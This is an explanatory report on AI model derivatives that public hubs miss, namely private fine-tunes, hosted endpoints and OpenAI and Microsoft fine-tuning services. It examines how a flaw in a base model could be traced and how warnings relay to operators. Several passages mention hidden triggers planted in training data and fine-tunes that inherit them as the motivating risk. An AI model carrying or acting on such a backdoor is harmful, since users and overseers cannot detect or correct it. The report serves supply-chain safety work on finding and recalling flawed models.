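# Model derivatives that public hubs do not show: private fine-tunes, hosted endpoints and embedded models

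## What a public model hub records about where models come from

A model derivative is an AI model made from the weights of an existing one. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. Training a large model from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing, so developers commonly adapt a finished general-purpose model, called the base model, to a narrower job such as answering a bank's customers or sorting medical notes. A base model is open-weight if its developer lets the public download the weights, which allows anyone with suitable hardware to make derivatives. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, so outsiders can adapt the model only through whatever service the developer offers.

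Derivatives matter for safety because they can inherit defects from their base model. Suppose researchers find that a popular base model tends to write insecure code, or that somebody planted a hidden trigger in its training data. Any model built from its weights may have the same defect, so anyone who wants to warn users has to find out which models those are. They can search a public hub, a website where people upload models for others to download, the largest of which is Hugging Face. But a hub shows only what people chose to upload and label, and many derivatives sit inside companies, behind paid services or in apps and devices. How much is missing depends partly on how the hub's record is created.

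### Ways of making one model from another

Fine-tuning continues the training of a base model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It produces a complete new set of weights, as large as the original. An adapter takes less computation to make, because its maker leaves the base weights unchanged and trains only a small set of extra numbers. These numbers alter the model's calculations, and they work only when a user loads them together with the base model.

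A quantised model is a copy that stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 4, for example, cuts the file to about a quarter of its size and lets the model run on cheaper machines, but the model loses some accuracy. Many quantised copies come in GGUF, a file format suited to running models on a local computer. A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one, so it has several parents.

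A distilled model is similar to these but is not a derivative in the sense used here, because its maker trains it on another model's outputs and does not need that model's weights.

### One field, filled in by the uploader

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, which is a folder of files with a public page. One of the files is the model card, a text document that describes the model and begins with a short block of structured data. Hugging Face's guide for uploaders, *Model Cards*, tells them to record the model's parent in that block by adding a `base_model` line with the parent's hub identifier, such as `HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta`. For a merge, the uploader lists several parents.

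The hub's software displays the parent on the new model's page and infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge, though the uploader can also set the relationship by hand. Visitors can filter the whole collection by listed parent. Filtering by a base model finds its children, and repeating the search on each new model found until no more turn up produces a model tree.

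Outsiders can do this for the entire hub. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the structured data for all 1.86 million models then public through Hugging Face's API, and used these declarations to link children to parents. In one of their examples, the tree of a language model from IBM's Granite family held 147 models, including the base, across five generations. The base had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantised copies.

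Each link in such a tree runs from a child model to its parent, and the person who made the child supplies it. IBM entered nothing about the 146 derivatives. Hugging Face's instructions do not include a step for comparing the two models' weights to confirm the link, so an uploader may name the wrong parent. An uploader may also leave the parent out.

If an uploader doesn't name a model's parent, a search starting from that parent can miss the model's descendants as well as the model itself. In the Granite tree, only two of the eighteen children had descendants of their own, and those two accounted for all 128 models in later generations. Had their uploaders not named the parent model, a search starting from IBM's model would have found 16 derivatives instead of 146. The 128 would still have been on the hub, but in two separate families, each under what looked like an original model. Their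 uploaders would have recorded their models' immediate parents accurately, and might not have known that the models went back to IBM.

The line takes hub identifiers, so an uploader who started from a model stored elsewhere has no identifier to enter.

It is harder to tell how often the line is missing. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67 per cent of the models in their collection. Because the line belongs in the card, the remaining third, roughly 600,000 models, had no ordinary place to record a parent. Some of those were surely original models or abandoned experiments with no parent. Many of the existing cards may also have lacked the line, so 67 per cent is better read as a rough ceiling on the share of models with a declared parent than as an estimate of it.

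Many software libraries automatically add structured data to the model card at upload, which may record a parent model that a hurried uploader would have left out. But Laufer and colleagues also found that cards get shorter from one generation to the next and rely more on templates and generated text. This leaves less documentation for models further from the base model, where someone tracing a flaw needs it most.

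### Undeclared and unlisted

Two different things can keep a derivative out of its base model's tree, and they call for different remedies.

An undeclared derivative is a model on the hub whose uploader did not name its parent. Anyone can still download it, read its files and run it. An investigator who suspects a connection can therefore use a provenance test, which compares the model's weights or behaviour with those of the presumed parent.

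An unlisted derivative appears on no public hub, so outsiders have no page to find, no file to test, and often no reason to suspect that the model exists. Its origin may still be well documented. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps it in a private repository can fill in the base_model line carefully, but only people with access to the repository can read it. Better labelling on public hubs would reduce the number of listed models with unclear origins, but not the number of unlisted derivatives.

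### How much is public

The number of public model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, an account of the company's summer report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The total had passed 3 million by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from another Chinese outlet, 凤凰网. In September, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds.

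In the summer figures, 85.6 per cent of public models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. A long list of derivatives can therefore overstate how far a flaw has spread in practice. The list can also understate the spread, because a company may download a model once and then serve it to millions of customers.

There is only one figure for the private part of the hub, and it is imprecise. On 29 May 2026 Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote on X that half of the models and datasets stored with the company are private. Delangue (2026) added that the proportion had been rising with the use of "buckets", a storage product for companies. If half of the models alone were private, there would be about as many private model repositories as public ones, which then numbered well over two million.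 But Delangue combined models and datasets and did not say whether he was measuring the number of repositories or the bytes stored. These measures could give very different answers, and since he mentioned a storage product, he could have meant either.

Not every private model is a derivative of somebody else's. Some are unfinished work that will appear later, and some are duplicates or failed runs. The figure still shows that the largest public hub also stores a very large number of private models, a use that Hugging Face advertises when it offers the same platform to internal teams. Hugging Face can count the private models it hosts, but an outsider who queries the public model tree cannot see how many of them derive from a given model.

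TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports Hugging Face's caveat that its statistics cover only activity inside the hub. They exclude use through an API (a connection by which one program sends requests to a model running elsewhere), private deployments and models distributed on other platforms.

### Two counts of the same family

The number of derivatives is unsettled even for the best-documented case, Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two totals came out within about a day of each other in mid-August 2026. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives on its hub, while Alibaba put the number at more than 300,000, about twice as many, in an emailed statement that Fortune (2026) reported.

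Timing cannot explain the gap between Hugging Face's figure and Alibaba's. Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives a growth rate of about 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of the year. At that rate, the hub would need around two years to reach Alibaba's figure. The autumn figure also supports this conclusion, as 凤凰网 reported that the hub's count had passed 170,000 by the end of November.

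The counting rule is a likelier source of the gap. Hugging Face (2026) itself gave two very different numbers for Qwen in its spring report.

| Date (2026) | Who counted | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Hugging Face | over 113,000 | derivatives of the Qwen family on the hub |
| March | Hugging Face | over 200,000 | all models on the hub that carry a Qwen tag |
| August | Hugging Face | 151,448 | Qwen-based derivatives on the hub |
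| August | Alibaba | over 300,000 | derivatives in the Qwen "ecosystem", with no rule given |
| November | Hugging Face | over 170,000 | derivatives built on Qwen |

A tag is a keyword on a model's page, and uploaders can add any they like. Counting by tag probably includes some undeclared derivatives, whose makers mentioned Qwen without filling in the parent. It may also include models that are not derivatives, such as those trained on Qwen's outputs. In March, counting by tag gave a total about 1.8 times the count by declared parent. If the same ratio held in August, the count by tag would have been about 268,000, which would close most of the gap with Alibaba's figure.

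The number of derivatives also depends on whether later generations are included. The IBM model described above had 18 derivatives counting only its children and 146 counting the whole tree. This matters for Qwen because the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in quantised and ready-to-fine-tune form. Somebody who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may correctly name that copy as the parent. The result then counts as a Qwen derivative only if the person counting looks beyond the immediate parent.

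Other platforms could account for part of the difference. Alibaba runs its own hub, ModelScope, which Hugging Face's figures exclude. In the same statement, Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads, while Hugging Face had recorded 2.045 billion. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) attributes that difference to Alibaba's counting across platforms. Alibaba may have counted derivatives the same way, though the coverage does not establish this. For other platforms alone to explain the gap in derivatives, ModelScope and the others would have to hold nearly 150,000 Qwen derivatives that are missing from Hugging Face. Adding up several hubs would also count a model twice if its maker uploaded it to two of them.

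Private models are the remaining candidate. Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud computing business, so it could conceivably have included models that customers built there and never published. Nothing connects Alibaba's claim to Delangue's figure of one half, although if half of all Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face were private, the full number would be about 303,000, almost exactly what Alibaba claimed. Delangue's figure covered every kind of model and dataset, and Alibaba has no obvious way of counting other people's private repositories on a competing hub.

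The published figures do not show which of these explanations is right, or how much each contributes. The counting rule seems most likely to explain the largest share of the difference, since Hugging Face's own two totals for March differ by about 87,000. Of the two August figures, 151,448 is more useful to someone tracing a flaw, because it counts public pages that anyone can check one by one. Alibaba published no list with its total of 300,000, so if some of those models are private, an outsider cannot tell which.

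The developer of a base model may know little more than anyone else about the models derived from it. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the hub. Alibaba's own Qwen team published 54 of them, fewer than one in 500. Outsiders made the rest without needing permission, and Alibaba learns of them by looking at the hub, as everyone else does.

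### Whether the flaw comes along

Even a complete tree would identify only the exposed models, which are those whose base model has the flaw. An exposed model is affected if the flaw remains after its maker's changes, and that can differ between branches. A quantised copy keeps the base model's weights in coarser form, so there is good reason to expect most learned behaviour, including flaws, to carry over. An adapter leaves the flawed weights in place and may or may not mask their effects. Fine-tuning alters the weights and could weaken a flaw, leave it untouched or add a new one, while a merge dilutes each parent with the others. Laufer and colleagues found in 2025 that two fine-tunes of the same model on the hub tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which is a reason not to assume that derivatives inherit their parent's traits. But they compared descriptive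 data such as licences, languages and tasks rather than the models' behaviour, so their result cannot show how often a backdoor or an unsafe behaviour survives. Finding that out requires testing the derivative itself, which an outsider can do with a model on a public hub but not with a file that never left a company's servers.

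## The difference between listing, identifying, contacting and correcting a derivative

People must find a derivative before they can test it, but they use "find" for four different abilities, and someone can have one without the next. Listing a derivative means knowing that it exists. Identifying it means knowing which base model it came from. Contacting means being able to reach its operator, the person or company that runs it. Correcting means being able to change the model or withdraw it from use.

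### Known models, unknown origins and silent operators

On 11 March 2026 a free, anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to dozens of models. Speculation soon settled on the Chinese company DeepSeek as its developer, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. The guess was reasonable because Hunter Alpha and DeepSeek's own chatbot both gave May 2025 as the limit of their training data. A week later the phone maker Xiaomi announced that the model was an early build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. Users could list and question Hunter Alpha, but the clues still pointed to the wrong company. An investigator who suspected that an anonymous model came from a flawed base would face the same difficulty.

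Many people who run Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own machine, leave their servers open to the internet, where anyone can check which models they hold. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which researchers at the security company SentinelOne produced with the scanning firm Censys, recorded 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families. The researchers had a fair idea of what the machines were running, but they often could not tell who was responsible for them. For 16 to 19 per cent of the servers, depending on the method, they could not even classify the network the machine was on.

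Every model on a hub has an uploader, but a username alone does not provide a contact address. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) counted 90,351 contributors to 505,277 language models on Hugging Face. They searched linked profiles on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found public email addresses for 5,981 contributors, about 7 per cent. They invited 697 of these people to take a survey and 50 did, though a security warning might well get a better response. A wider search would have found more addresses, and visitors can usually leave a comment on a model's page, though the uploader may not read it.

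Contacting a derivative's operator does not give anyone the ability to correct the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed a small text classifier that a security scanner had flagged because its file format allows hidden code to run when a program loads the weights. Twenty-four fine-tunes on Hugging Face have public pages that give it as their parent, so anyone can list and identify them. Only four had moved to a safer format. The other twenty may or may not be dangerous, since nobody has scanned most of them and a fine-tune normally comes with a newly written file. But neither the scanner's operator nor the maker of the original can replace those files. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to all users, while open-weight developers cannot recall copies already downloaded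 or make users adopt an update.

A company can sometimes correct a derivative without first identifying it or reaching the customer who uses it. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and this happens whether or not the customer read the notice. A cloud company can switch off a rented server without knowing which model it runs. Both are blunt forms of correction, because the customer loses a service and does not automatically get a sound replacement.

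### Coverage

Some notation makes it easier to compare what different parties know. Let D be the set of all derivatives of one base model, and |D| the number of models in it. For any party P, such as the developer, a hub or a cloud company, let K(P) be the part of D that P has on record, meaning the models that P can both list and identify. Then

coverage(P) = |K(P)| ÷ |D|

Suppose P has 400 derivatives on record and has correctly identified and checked every one. Its coverage is 80 per cent if |D| is 500, but 1 per cent if |D| is 40,000. The record would be the same in both cases, because only the number of missing derivatives differs, so P cannot learn its coverage by keeping the record more carefully. It needs some reason from outside the record to think that little is missing, such as control over the only means of making a derivative. A closed service like OpenAI's may have that control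 over the fine-tunes it makes for customers.

Researchers who map the AI industry have the same problem with companies. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) ran automated searches starting from 36 large model providers and extracted business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. The resulting dataset, which anyone can download, names about 9,700 organisations. The researchers call it "necessarily incomplete" because public documents leave out private deals, and they warn that it is densest around the providers where the search began. They can describe the direction of the bias, but they can't calculate what share of the industry the dataset covers because they have no full list of organisations.

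A coverage figure also needs a date. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for open Ollama servers almost every day for a year, up to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses, but only 16,059 responded on the last day, and about a quarter of the total were seen on only one day. Dividing the accumulated list by the number still responding would give a "coverage" of more than 900 per cent. Some of this turnover is only apparent, because a machine can change its address and keep running, but a warning sent to the old address still won't reach its operator.

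### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A developer releases an open-weight model, and 1,000 derivatives of it now exist.

| Where the derivative is | Number |
|---|---|
| Public hub page that names the base model | 300 |
| Public hub page that does not name it | 100 |
| Private hub repository that names it | 100 |
| Cloud A, but not the hub | 180 |
| Cloud B, but not the hub | 120 |
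| A company's own servers only | 150 |
| Inside a product only | 50 |

Of the 300 models in the first row, 40 also have a copy in Cloud A and a different 20 have one in Cloud B. We assume that each cloud provider knows the base of every model its customers keep there, which is generous, and that the developer has no information except the hub's public pages.

| Party | Calculation | Derivatives on record | Coverage |
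|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 300 | 300 | 30% |
| Hub | 300 + 100 | 400 | 40% |
| Cloud A | 180 + 40 | 220 | 22% |
| Cloud B | 120 + 20 | 140 | 14% |
| All four together | 400 + 220 + 140 − 60 | 700 | 70% |

The hub stores 500 derivatives but can identify only 400 of them. The developer adds no derivatives to the combined list, because the hub already has every one the developer can see.

The remaining 300 derivatives are the 100 undeclared ones, the 150 on companies' own servers and the 50 in products. Each has an operator, who may well remember which base model it used. If two-thirds of these operators kept a record of it, another 200 records exist, and all parties' records together cover 90 per cent of D, although no single party's records cover more than 40 per cent.

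Assembling the joint list would be hard even if everybody wanted to help. The hub and the clouds would have to show each other what their customers keep private, which they normally have contractual and commercial reasons to refuse. They would also have to recognise the same model under different names. The three lists add up to 760 entries, and removing the 60 duplicates means matching entries one by one. A digital fingerprint of the file finds exact copies, but it no longer matches once somebody has converted the model to another format. Nobody knows whom to ask for the 200 notes kept by individual operators.

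Researchers use the term "accountability horizon" for this limit on how far each organisation can see along a supply chain. *Position is Power* (2025) applies it to system prompts, the standing instructions that companies add to a model. Each company can see only the instructions it wrote, so when a product shows bias, the company cannot tell whether its own prompt or another company's caused it.

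A method that ecologists use to count animals avoids merging all the lists, but it gives a poor estimate of |D| in this example. It multiplies the sizes of two lists and divides by the number of entries that appear on both. For the hub and Cloud A, this gives 400 × 220 ÷ 40 = 2,200, more than twice the true number. The method assumes that a model on the hub is as likely as any other to be in Cloud A. In the example, companies seldom publish the models they keep in a cloud, so the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. Clouds A and B have no models in common, so for them the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

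### Passing a warning along

Suppliers can use these scattered records to spread a warning without anyone assembling them. In relayed notice, each party warns only its own customers and asks them to warn theirs. For example, under the US guidelines for recalls of food, drugs and similar products in eCFR's *Recall communications*, the recalling firm notifies the businesses it supplied directly and, where appropriate, tells them to notify their own customers who received the product.

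In the invented example, the developer would publish a warning, and the hub would forward it to the owners of the 400 derivatives on its record. The two cloud providers would forward it to the owners of 220 and 140 derivatives. The operators of 700 derivatives would get at least one notice, and no company would have to reveal its customer list.

AI companies already run parts of such a system to announce retirements. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic notified developers using Claude Opus 4.5 that the model would retire on 22 January 2027. The company emails customers who use the model through its own API, but advises those on cloud platforms to check their dates themselves rather than rely on an email. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock sends its own notices, on dates that may differ from the developer's, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Microsoft writes to people with certain roles on each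 customer subscription that has a retiring OpenAI model deployed. Since these companies know which customers have deployed which model, they could presumably send warnings about flaws the same way. They would have less time to prepare than for a retirement, which they plan weeks or months ahead.

### Where the chain breaks

A warning relayed from one party to the next stops at the first party that does not know whom to tell. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies respond to software flaws, treats this as a standard problem. A company whose code is in other firms' products may not know which firms those are, and CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that going public then helps to identify them. For the 200 derivatives in the example that exist only on private servers or in products, a public announcement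 may be the only warning that arrives, but attackers can read it too. Keeping the flaw secret while everyone prepares a fix is also difficult, because a leak becomes more likely with every party that knows. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, says such coordination is likely to be especially relevant to AI because one flaw often affects models from several providers.

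Public warnings may also prompt few upgrades. Xu and colleagues studied five known security flaws in the Ollama software and found that, for each flaw, between 0.43 and 2.90 per cent of the addresses running an affected version later upgraded in place. The true share may be higher, because the scans could not follow machines that changed address before upgrading.

An operator may also receive a warning and not realise that it applies, because the notice names the base model and the operator may know only the immediate parent. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 27.9 per cent of people who publish models and 31.4 per cent of people who build software with them had been able to trace a model's lineage. The groups were small, with 50 and 95 volunteers, but the result suggests that many recipients could not connect a warning about a distant ancestor with the model they run.

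Others understand the warning and still do not act. In November 2025 the company ByHeart recalled its infant formula during an outbreak of botulism. The FDA, the US regulator for food and drugs, reported that officials made more than 4,000 checks on shops and found the formula still on sale in over 175 locations across 36 states, in one case for more than three weeks. It sent warning letters to several large retailers that had been notified of the recall. Those shops had a legal duty to act and inspectors checking on them, but when an AI company passes on a warning about a model, the recipients may have no such duty and face no inspections.

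These losses compound along the chain. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* gives the example of a flaw in an Android component. The component's developer had to fix it, Google had to add the fix to Android, and the phone maker and then the network carrier had to adapt the new version before it reached the user. Each extra step lowered the chance that the fix would arrive in time, or at all. If each of four handovers independently succeeded 80 per cent of the time, only 41 per cent of users would get the fix.

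The sender cannot see where a warning stopped unless the recipients report back. For US recalls, eCFR's *Recall status reports* asks the firm to tell the FDA, generally every two to four weeks, how many of the businesses it supplied have been notified and how many have responded. Microsoft sends its retirement notices from an unmonitored mailbox. A cloud company could report such totals to a model's developer without naming any customers, and the developer would then know roughly how many derivatives the warning had reached. The totals would leave out every derivative whose operator was never in the chain, so the developer still could not calculate what share of all derivatives the warning had reached.

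## Fine-tunes made inside a closed model service

A company that makes every derivative on its own machines does not need others to report them. OpenAI has been in this position with the fine-tunes that customers order through its API. The customer supplies examples and pays for the training, while OpenAI trains, stores and runs the new model. The customer never holds the weights of the base model or the fine-tune.

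### What a fine-tuning job leaves on record

Suppose an online shop wants a model that sorts its customers' emails. Following OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the shop collects sample emails with the correct answers and uploads them in one file. The file needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. The shop then creates a fine-tuning job by sending OpenAI the file's identifier, the name of a base model, and a training method if it does not want the default.

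In OpenAI's example of a finished fine-tuning job, training took about fifteen minutes. The job's record lists the base model, `gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14` (the April 2025 version of a small model in the GPT-4.1 family), the training file's identifier, the settings, the start and finish times, an identifier for the organisation that owns the job, and the new model's name, `ft:gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14:openai::BTz2REMH`. The colons in that name separate a marker for fine-tunes, the base model, the organisation, an optional label (empty here) and a unique code. To use the model, the customer puts its name in each request. OpenAI's machines run the model and return only the answer.

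On Hugging Face, uploaders declare a model's parent after making the model, and they may forget to. OpenAI's system has to load a base model before training it, so every fine-tune should have a recorded parent. A customer may also use one of its earlier fine-tunes as the base. The new record contains the name of that fine-tune, and OpenAI can trace it job by job to the original model as long as it keeps the older records.

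A single OpenAI fine-tuning job can leave several working models with the same base and owner, which makes fine-tunes harder to count. OpenAI saves a full copy of the model after each pass through the training data, and customers can use the copies from the last three passes, each under its own name.

Customers' fine-tuning job records do not cover all of a model's derivatives. OpenAI makes specialised versions of its own models, such as the Codex variants for programming, and presumably tracks them separately. When a customer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, the job record lists only the small model as the base.

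### From the record to the four abilities

A single fine-tuning job record gives OpenAI most of what the operator of a public hub lacks. OpenAI can use it to list the new model by name, identify its base model, and trace the organisation identifier to a customer account. OpenAI can also correct the model because it runs the model itself and can refuse any request.

OpenAI already uses its access to customers' fine-tunes to test them before they go into service. According to the safety section of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the tests cover 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was responsible. None of the categories covers insecure code or hidden triggers, so a fine-tune could inherit either flaw and still pass. But OpenAI could use the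 same access to run a new test on every fine-tune of a flawed base model and find which ones inherited the flaw.

Repairing a fine-tune is harder than blocking it. Correcting the base model would not correct the fine-tunes already made from it, because training has changed their weights. OpenAI could repeat each job on the new base, since the job's record lists the training file, the settings and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. That would work only if the file still existed, and the customer would have to test the result again.

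Faults in the software around a model are easier to fix. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made two of its hosted models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, worse at understanding images, according to its *Changelog*. Customers did not have to install anything, but OpenAI advised those who used images to rerun their evaluations and retry the affected work.

Outsiders can see very little of the fine-tuning done inside a closed model service. OpenAI's public documents show which base models customers have fine-tuned, but they don't list or count the fine-tunes. An individual name becomes public mainly when a customer publishes it, as one did in *All GPT-4.1-nano Fine-Tuned Models Returning “Model Not Found” Since Today*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum. Readers could tell from the complaint which company owned the model and that it came from GPT-4.1 nano.

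### Shutting down fine-tunes by base model

OpenAI has shut down large groups of fine-tunes for ordinary commercial reasons, and these shutdowns are the best public evidence of what its records allow it to do. On 22 April 2026 it announced that six groups would stop working on 23 October. Its retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, listed them by base model: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, and the older babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

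OpenAI did shut down the base models. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, a report in the Brazilian magazine BIT, confirmed on 27 October that OpenAI had withdrawn older versions of GPT-4 and o1 four days earlier. Batista did not mention fine-tunes, but by 18 November OpenAI had removed the entire October batch, including the six groups of fine-tunes, from its list of upcoming shutdowns. The fine-tunes very likely stopped on the same day as the base models, although the evidence for them is less direct.

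A shutdown by group shows that OpenAI can correct fine-tunes according to their base model. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI can list them, because the company could, for example, refuse every request for a name that begins with `ft:gpt-4-0613` without knowing how many such models exist.

OpenAI's emails are better evidence. The company says it writes to customers who are actively using a model it plans to retire, which requires matching requests to organisations and organisations to email addresses. The strongest evidence is a rule that took effect on 2 July 2026, which barred an organisation from training new models if it had not used a fine-tune in the previous 60 days. To apply the rule, OpenAI had to check whether each organisation had sent a request to a fine-tune since early May.

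An organisation that has left its fine-tune idle may not count as an active user, and could miss an emailed warning about it. The July rule did not disable existing models, so the organisation could start using an idle one again after the warning was sent. OpenAI's general promise to notify all affected customers may cover these cases. The company also publishes shutdown dates in a form that customers' software can check automatically.

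A provider with good records can still send inaccurate notices. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the developer forum, reproduces the April email with a correction, because OpenAI had wrongly announced the end of the model text-embedding-3-small. The email also gave an October date for a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already switched off in March.

An emailed warning may also reach only the API customer. Batista advised developers to check third-party products that hide the model's name in a settings field. Someone who bought such a product from OpenAI's customer would depend on that customer to pass the warning on.

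### Fine-tunes that outlive their base

Checking only the base models currently on offer would not have found every exposed fine-tune. OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`, in September 2024. Fine-tunes of that version could keep running until October 2026, according to a table that a forum user compiled from OpenAI's announcements. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), from a small technology news site, traces the difference to 2023 notices in which OpenAI exempted fine-tunes from the retirement of their base models.

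OpenAI also grouped the fine-tunes of several GPT-3.5 Turbo versions together for the October shutdown. If only one version had a flaw, shutting down the whole group would also stop fine-tunes of the unaffected versions. OpenAI should be able to use the base model field in each job record to shut down only the flawed version's fine-tunes, but the October shutdown did not require this.

Two malfunctions show what customers would experience if OpenAI disabled a group of fine-tunes without warning. In the GPT-4.1 nano complaint, the customer could still list old jobs, but every request to the resulting models failed. *Gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini family fine-tuned models failing (2026)* describes a similar breakdown on 19 February, when a customer's fine-tunes stopped working in production while the base models kept working. The customer received an error message with instructions to check the request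 and try again, which would be poor advice for someone whose model had been disabled as unsafe.

OpenAI's engineers also monitor such groups. The company has reported an incident on its public status page titled *Increased error rates for chat completions endpoint on gpt-3.5-turbo fine tunes*.

### No public recall over a flaw

OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but it reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. In the August version of its policy, it promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases. The exception would allow it to withdraw a dangerous fine-tune quickly.

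OpenAI's published retirement notices, and its changelog from late May to early November 2026, list no case of the company warning customers about fine-tunes or withdrawing them because their base model had a flaw. The nearest example is the image bug in September, which concerned base models. OpenAI could have handled other cases by private email. Without a public case, outsiders cannot judge how quickly it would find the affected models, or whether it would disable them before telling their owners.

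On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tunes, on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave three months' notice instead of six, and gave no reason. There is therefore no good basis for reading the short notice as a sign that OpenAI was responding to a safety flaw.

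### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is now closing the service that creates these records. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and the 60-day rule followed in July. From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to start a new training job. OpenAI says more advanced models have made fine-tuning less necessary (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

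OpenAI told customers in May that their existing fine-tunes would keep running until it retired the base models, according to an email quoted in another forum thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Those retirements have come quickly. The January dates had not changed by mid-November, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the last models in its fine-tuning guide still running, on 14 January. A customer who trains a model on the final permitted day will be able to use it for about eight days.

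For most customers, the record of a fine-tune will remain after the model becomes unavailable, but some may keep access for longer. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity, meaning machines set aside for them, after a model leaves the standard API, but it does not say whether this includes fine-tunes.

The wind-down could also lead customers to make future derivatives that OpenAI has no record of. One customer in the thread about the April email wrote that, because of the shutdowns, they would turn to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. If that customer retrains an open-weight model on its own servers, OpenAI's job record will cover only the old fine-tune.

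### The same base model at Microsoft

Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's closed models through Foundry, its cloud platform for AI, and trains and runs customised versions there. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* describes almost the same procedure as OpenAI's. The customer uploads a training file, chooses a base model and receives a record of the job, but sends the request to Microsoft.

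Microsoft has also kept fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini available longer than OpenAI has. In February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that Foundry would be the only provider of fine-tuning for the two models from April. Customers who signed up by the end of March could keep training until at least the end of September. davevoutila also invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and reuse their existing code.

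A customer who accepted could have ended up with two fine-tunes of the same base model, trained on the same data, one at OpenAI and one at Microsoft. Each company's records would cover only its own fine-tune, so neither company could tell from them that the other fine-tune existed.

The two companies also retire fine-tunes on different dates. Microsoft says fine-tuned models follow a different schedule from their base models, whereas OpenAI now retires both together. The Foundry dates below are from Microsoft's February announcement and may have changed since.

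| Fine-tunes of | OpenAI stops running them | Foundry stops running them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 14 January 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | one year after training ends |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | one year after training ends |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | one year after training ends |

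For the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, training in Foundry ends when Microsoft retires the base model, so their fine-tunes should remain available for a year after that. GPT-4o fine-tunes have a similar extension. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, from the monitoring service Change Radar, gave 31 March 2026 as the retirement date for standard GPT-4o deployments in Foundry and 1 October for other types. On that schedule, GPT-4o fine-tunes continue for six months to a year after Microsoft retires the base model.

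If OpenAI found a flaw in GPT-4o, it could find the fine-tunes it had made by searching its own job records. To find the ones Microsoft had made, it would need access to Foundry's records or Microsoft's help. For newer closed models, it might also have to ask Amazon, whose Bedrock service added GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in June 2026.

It is not clear how much OpenAI can already see, which depends on its contract with Microsoft and on what Microsoft promises customers about privacy. Microsoft does not mention OpenAI receiving customers' names, their training data or a list of their models in its announcement or its instructions for creating a job, but the companies could share such information under terms that neither document describes. Microsoft reported in the announcement that "hundreds of customers" had sent trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, through fine-tuned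 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but it did not say how many models those customers had.

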